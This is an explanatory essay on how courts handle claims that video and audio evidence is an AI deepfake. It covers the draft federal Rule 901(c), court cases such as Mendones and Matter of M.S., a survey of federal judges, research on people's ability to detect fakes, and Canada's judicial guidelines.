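Courts have mostly rejected unsupported claims that recordings were faked. A memo by Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham, collects recent examples for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that someone had inserted speech into police and surveillance footage, and he pointed to a 2.44-second "jolt" in the picture. The police and the casino's side submitted statements,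 including one from a forensic analyst, that the files were the originals. The judge watched the footage and found no alteration.

In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa sexual abuse case, an appeals court rejected the defendant's deepfake theory as speculation because he had no evidence for it. In October 2026, the legal blog internetcases reported an Iowa Supreme Court ruling that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake is not enough to exclude it from evidence.

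In *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case that New York's highest court decided in February 2026, the disputed videos appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The room and its furniture matched the real home, but the court held by four votes to three that this did not authenticate the videos. The majority noted that fabricated videos usually build on details of real places, and that a person who had held the files was skilled with technology.

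The majority was right that matching furniture doesn't prove a video is genuine, since the gate in the fake Evin prison video also matched the real one. But the dissenters had a good objection. Judge Singas wrote that the majority was demanding an expert to answer a deepfake claim "regardless of whether that incantation has any evidentiary support". If every party has to disprove fabrication before anyone has given a reason to suspect it, people who can't afford an expert will be unable to use genuine recordings as evidence.

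### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

Judge Singas contrasted the ruling with Rule 901(c), a federal draft that the Advisory Committee has been developing to address this problem. The committee's chair, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, sets out the latest text in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, "in whole or in part", must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Saying that deepfakes are easy to make is not enough. If the challenger meets that standard, the party offering the item must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court allows otherwise.

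The second step changes the judge's job, because a judge who thought a video was 70 percent likely to be fake would have to exclude it, regardless of what a jury might have concluded.

The draft would also give less weight to a witness who identifies a voice. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a dispute over a settlement, one side offered a recording of a phone call and the other called it a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because someone who knew the defendant's voice identified it. Under the draft's explanatory note, such testimony would ordinarily not be enough once the challenger had met the first step, because a witness who knows a person well may sincerely mistake a fake for a real recording.

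Suppose that, after hearing the challenger's evidence, a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a recording is genuine (odds of 2 to 3). A friend of the supposed speaker then testifies that she recognises the voice. If she would recognise 95 percent of genuine recordings and be fooled by only 10 percent of fakes, her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and raises the probability to 86 percent. If good voice clones would fool her 80 percent of the time, the ratio is about 1.2 and the probability rises only to 44 percent. In that case the judge would exclude the recording, even though the friend is honest and knows the voice well.

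This reasoning applies less to a witness who made the recording. She could lie, or someone could have altered the file later, but a good imitation won't fool her about whether she filmed the event. The word "ordinarily" allows a judge to treat her differently.

A party that needs more than a witness can offer the source device. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose *Forbes* article Capra reproduces, thinks examining that device is the only method that consistently settles a serious dispute. On a phone, he can check whether a picture is in sequence among thousands of others and whether the system logged its creation. A threatening message that appears in a screenshot but not in the phone's message database or backups was probably fabricated. A documented chain of custody also helps, and investigators who followed the Berkeley Protocol will already have one for online material.

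### Gaps in the draft

The draft rule covers only generative AI. If someone uses a model to change the badge on a soldier's uniform, the words "in part" bring the picture under the new rule. If they paste in the badge by hand with ordinary editing software, the old, lower standard applies, though the picture is just as false. A challenger may be able to show that the badge is wrong but not which kind of software changed it.

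The committee chose the narrower wording partly on the advice of Rebecca Delfino, a law professor. She warned that a rule covering all AI would invite challenges to ordinary security footage that someone had merely sharpened. Her concern is valid, since phones and cameras now process almost every picture. But a rule based on whether someone materially changed what a recording shows would cover both badges but not sharpened footage.

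It is also unclear how much evidence a challenger needs for the first step. If a sworn denial is enough, almost anyone can reach the second step. If it isn't, a man faced with a fake recording of himself making a threat may have nothing else to offer, because a very good fake leaves little for an expert to find.

Under another proposal, from Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a specialist in law and computing, the challenger would also have to make an initial showing. The other side would then have to show that the item's value as evidence outweighs the prejudice to the challenger, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). This test could admit a recording that the judge thinks is probably fake, or exclude one she thinks is probably real, so the federal draft deals more directly with authenticity. Delfino proposed having judges decide authenticity instead of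 juries, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

### Whether courts need a new rule

Capra's main argument for the draft is that the current standard of proof is too low. A court can already ignore an unsupported claim that a recording is fake, but when a challenger produces evidence of fakery, the recording still goes to the jury under Rule 901 if a reasonable juror could believe it is genuine. He compares the draft to the rules on expert testimony, which require judges to keep unreliable experts away from juries.

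He also points out that federal rules change slowly. If the committee had sent the draft out for public comment in May 2026, it could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest. If the committee waits until fakes are common in court, judges will spend years handling them under the old standard.

Ed Cheng, another law professor, thinks the existing rules will be adequate. In an essay that Capra quotes, he argues that jurors will trust recordings less as forgeries spread. Like the philosopher Regina Rini, he expects a recording to become about as credible as the person who presents it. Courts already rely on cross-examination and expert evidence when jurors trust eyewitnesses too much, and Cheng would treat videos the same way. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts had sufficient tools and still thinks so, according to Starling Lab (2026).

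Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for a long time before their expectations adjust. Even then, they would trust all videos less, genuine and fake alike, so courts would still have to tell them apart.

In practice, the two sides disagree about fewer cases than this suggests. Most courts already dismiss a claim of fabrication made without evidence, with New York the main exception. The second step would therefore matter mainly when a challenger has real evidence and the judge thinks the recording is probably fake. Whether that is worth a new rule depends partly on how often it happens.

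### What 931 judges reported

In November 2025, Furman suggested a survey on how often deepfake evidence was a problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, sent the survey to federal trial and bankruptcy judges in January 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. Of the 931 judges who answered (a 45 percent response rate), 15 had seen a recording challenged as a deepfake. Ten had seen one such challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four each, for a total of 24 to 28 over two years.

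| Question | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Did they, or would they, require an initial showing from the challenger? | 8 of 17 said yes | 745 of 905 said yes (82%) |
| Should the authentication rules change to address deepfakes? | 5 of 15 said yes | 487 of 889 said yes (55%) |

The 17 judges in the first row include two who had skipped the question about whether they had met a challenge.

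Judges with experience seem less keen on a new rule, perhaps because they managed without one. But the group is small, so the difference could be due to chance. If 55 percent of all judges wanted a change, a random group of 15 would include five or fewer supporters about 8 percent of the time.

The researchers also asked judges what evidence they would want in support of a challenge to a recording. Of the 679 comments from judges who had not faced such a challenge, 42 percent described some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and only 3 percent asked for an expert. Accepting minimal evidence would help someone who has little more than his own denial. Some judges said they would accept a contradiction with facts outside the recording, for example that it shows a person in a place he has never visited.

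The count of 15 could be too high or too low. The researchers could trace four of the cases that judges named, and one of those involved a zoomed-in clip rather than a deepfake. But judges can't report a fake that nobody challenged. The survey also left out state judges, who heard the New York and Iowa cases and handle most family disputes.

### The informant in Texas

One of the four traceable cases was *United States v. Hernandez*, in the Western District of Texas. An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later had that case dismissed without explaining why, and its docket contains no ruling on whether the evidence was authentic. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

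A judge mentioned the case when asked about deepfakes, but the Federal Judicial Center describes the evidence only as false and does not say how the informant made it, so it is unclear whether AI was involved. The case is still good evidence that a false recording can do serious harm without appearing in any count of court rulings.

Draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment, because the federal rules on authentication don't apply to grand juries. Grand juries also decide whether to indict without hearing from the defence, so at that stage only the investigators could test the recording, by asking for the informant's device or looking for a second source.

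A rule that applies only after someone challenges a recording also can't help in an emergency hearing if the person who would challenge it is absent. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, told NBC News that his wife could easily clone his voice and take a fake threat to a courthouse, and that a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time".

### What exposed the exhibits in Mendones

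In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski found in 2025 that two of them were deepfakes. The speaker was monotone and robotic, her lip movements didn't match her words, and she didn't pause where a person would.

The judge also compared them with an authentic video of Haas. The accent, pace, gestures and word choice were so different that she concluded the figures in the two exhibits were not the same person. In another exhibit, someone had pasted a man in colour into a black-and-white doorbell-camera picture. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but the plaintiffs' account of how they made it required features that first appeared on the iPhone 15.

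Kolakowski dismissed the plaintiffs' case as a punishment. She remained suspicious of their other evidence but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine it.

Capra calls this "one of the worst deepfakes ever", and most of what gave it away would be easy to avoid now. Current video models match lips to speech much better, and a forger can rewrite metadata. Comparison with a known recording is a stronger check, but it also depends on the clone being poor. Even if the videos had been better, the judge could have called Haas to court and asked whether she made them.

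The threat of losing a case may deter some litigants, but only those who expect to be caught. Kolakowski's remark about her other exhibits suggests that a more careful forger might have gone undetected.

### How well people judge recordings

If judges are to keep fakes from juries, it matters whether they recognise fakes better than jurors do. Capra thinks they will, because they see disputed evidence repeatedly. In *The Authentication Illusion*, Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces their summary of the results.

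The participants judged whether 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text were authentic or AI-generated. Overall they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They did no better than chance on images and audio, and worse than chance on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as real and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake.

Legal training made no difference to how accurately participants judged the material. Their confidence was also a poor guide, since they were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately. A juror who feels certain that a video is fake may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who is unsure.

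A harder or easier set than the 28 items the researchers chose would have changed the scores. Sorting isolated items also differs from sitting through a trial, where jurors learn who made a recording and hear a lawyer question that person. The study is therefore strong evidence against deciding authenticity by looking and listening alone, but weaker evidence that juries will misjudge a recording after hearing the rest of the evidence.

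It also undercuts one reason for giving the decision to judges, because they don't appear to be any better at spotting fakes. Their advantage is that they can hold a hearing before trial, have an expert examine a phone, and require a party to account for everyone who held a file. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier want courts to do this routinely. They would keep the draft's higher standard of proof but let a challenger trigger it with a specific reason to suspect AI. Their version would also cover genuine evidence that AI had materially altered.

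### Where the draft stands

In 2025 the committee put off a decision, keeping the draft ready without publishing it for comment, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts. It did the same in May 2026, when Furman, citing the survey, reported that few courts had yet faced deepfakes. The committee wanted to hear from technical experts first.

The Advisory Committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes the purpose of that month's symposium as deciding whether two draft rules were necessary, one on evidence that may be a deepfake and the other, Rule 707, on evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to establish what is genuine, and OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way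 to spot them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

That warning is a reason to act soon, but it also raises a problem for the draft's first step. If experts can't reliably detect a fake, a challenger will struggle to produce evidence of fabrication from the file itself and will have to rely on an alibi, a missing original or a gap in the chain of custody.

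The meeting doesn't seem to have brought a rule closer. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, from early November, reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. It cites worries about the burden on litigators, the pace of the technology and how to define AI. The parent committee, which must approve any draft before the public can comment, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*. On the timetable Capra described, a draft approved for comment in spring 2027 could not take effect before December 2029, and Rule 901's low threshold applies until then.

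### Canada's guidance without a new rule

Canada has chosen to advise its judges through non-binding guidelines instead of changing the law. The Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines in October 2026 to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that they apply tools judges already have, including authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination.

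The council warns judges about fabricated evidence and about the "deepfake defence", its name for using the liar's dividend in court. It advises them to decide whether a recording is fake based on the rest of the evidence, and neither to accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration.

In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario case from 2025, the court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but it rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. A United States federal judge would probably have reached the same result under draft Rule 901(c), because unsupported claims would have failed at the rule's first step.

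When a challenger does have evidence, the American draft would require the other side to prove authenticity to a higher standard, but the Canadian guidelines can't raise the standard because they don't change the law. A Canadian judge who decides a case herself can still give a doubtful recording little weight. This safeguard is less useful with a jury, whose members will have already watched the recording when she tells them to be careful with it.

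Mach (2026) reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* that Canadian litigators expect more fake evidence and more false claims of fakery. *Medow* was a fairly easy case, since the police had held the footage from the start and the defendant had nothing to support his claim. A harder case would involve a single clip from a stranger's phone, a witness who sincerely recognises the voice, and a defendant who can show that he was somewhere else.
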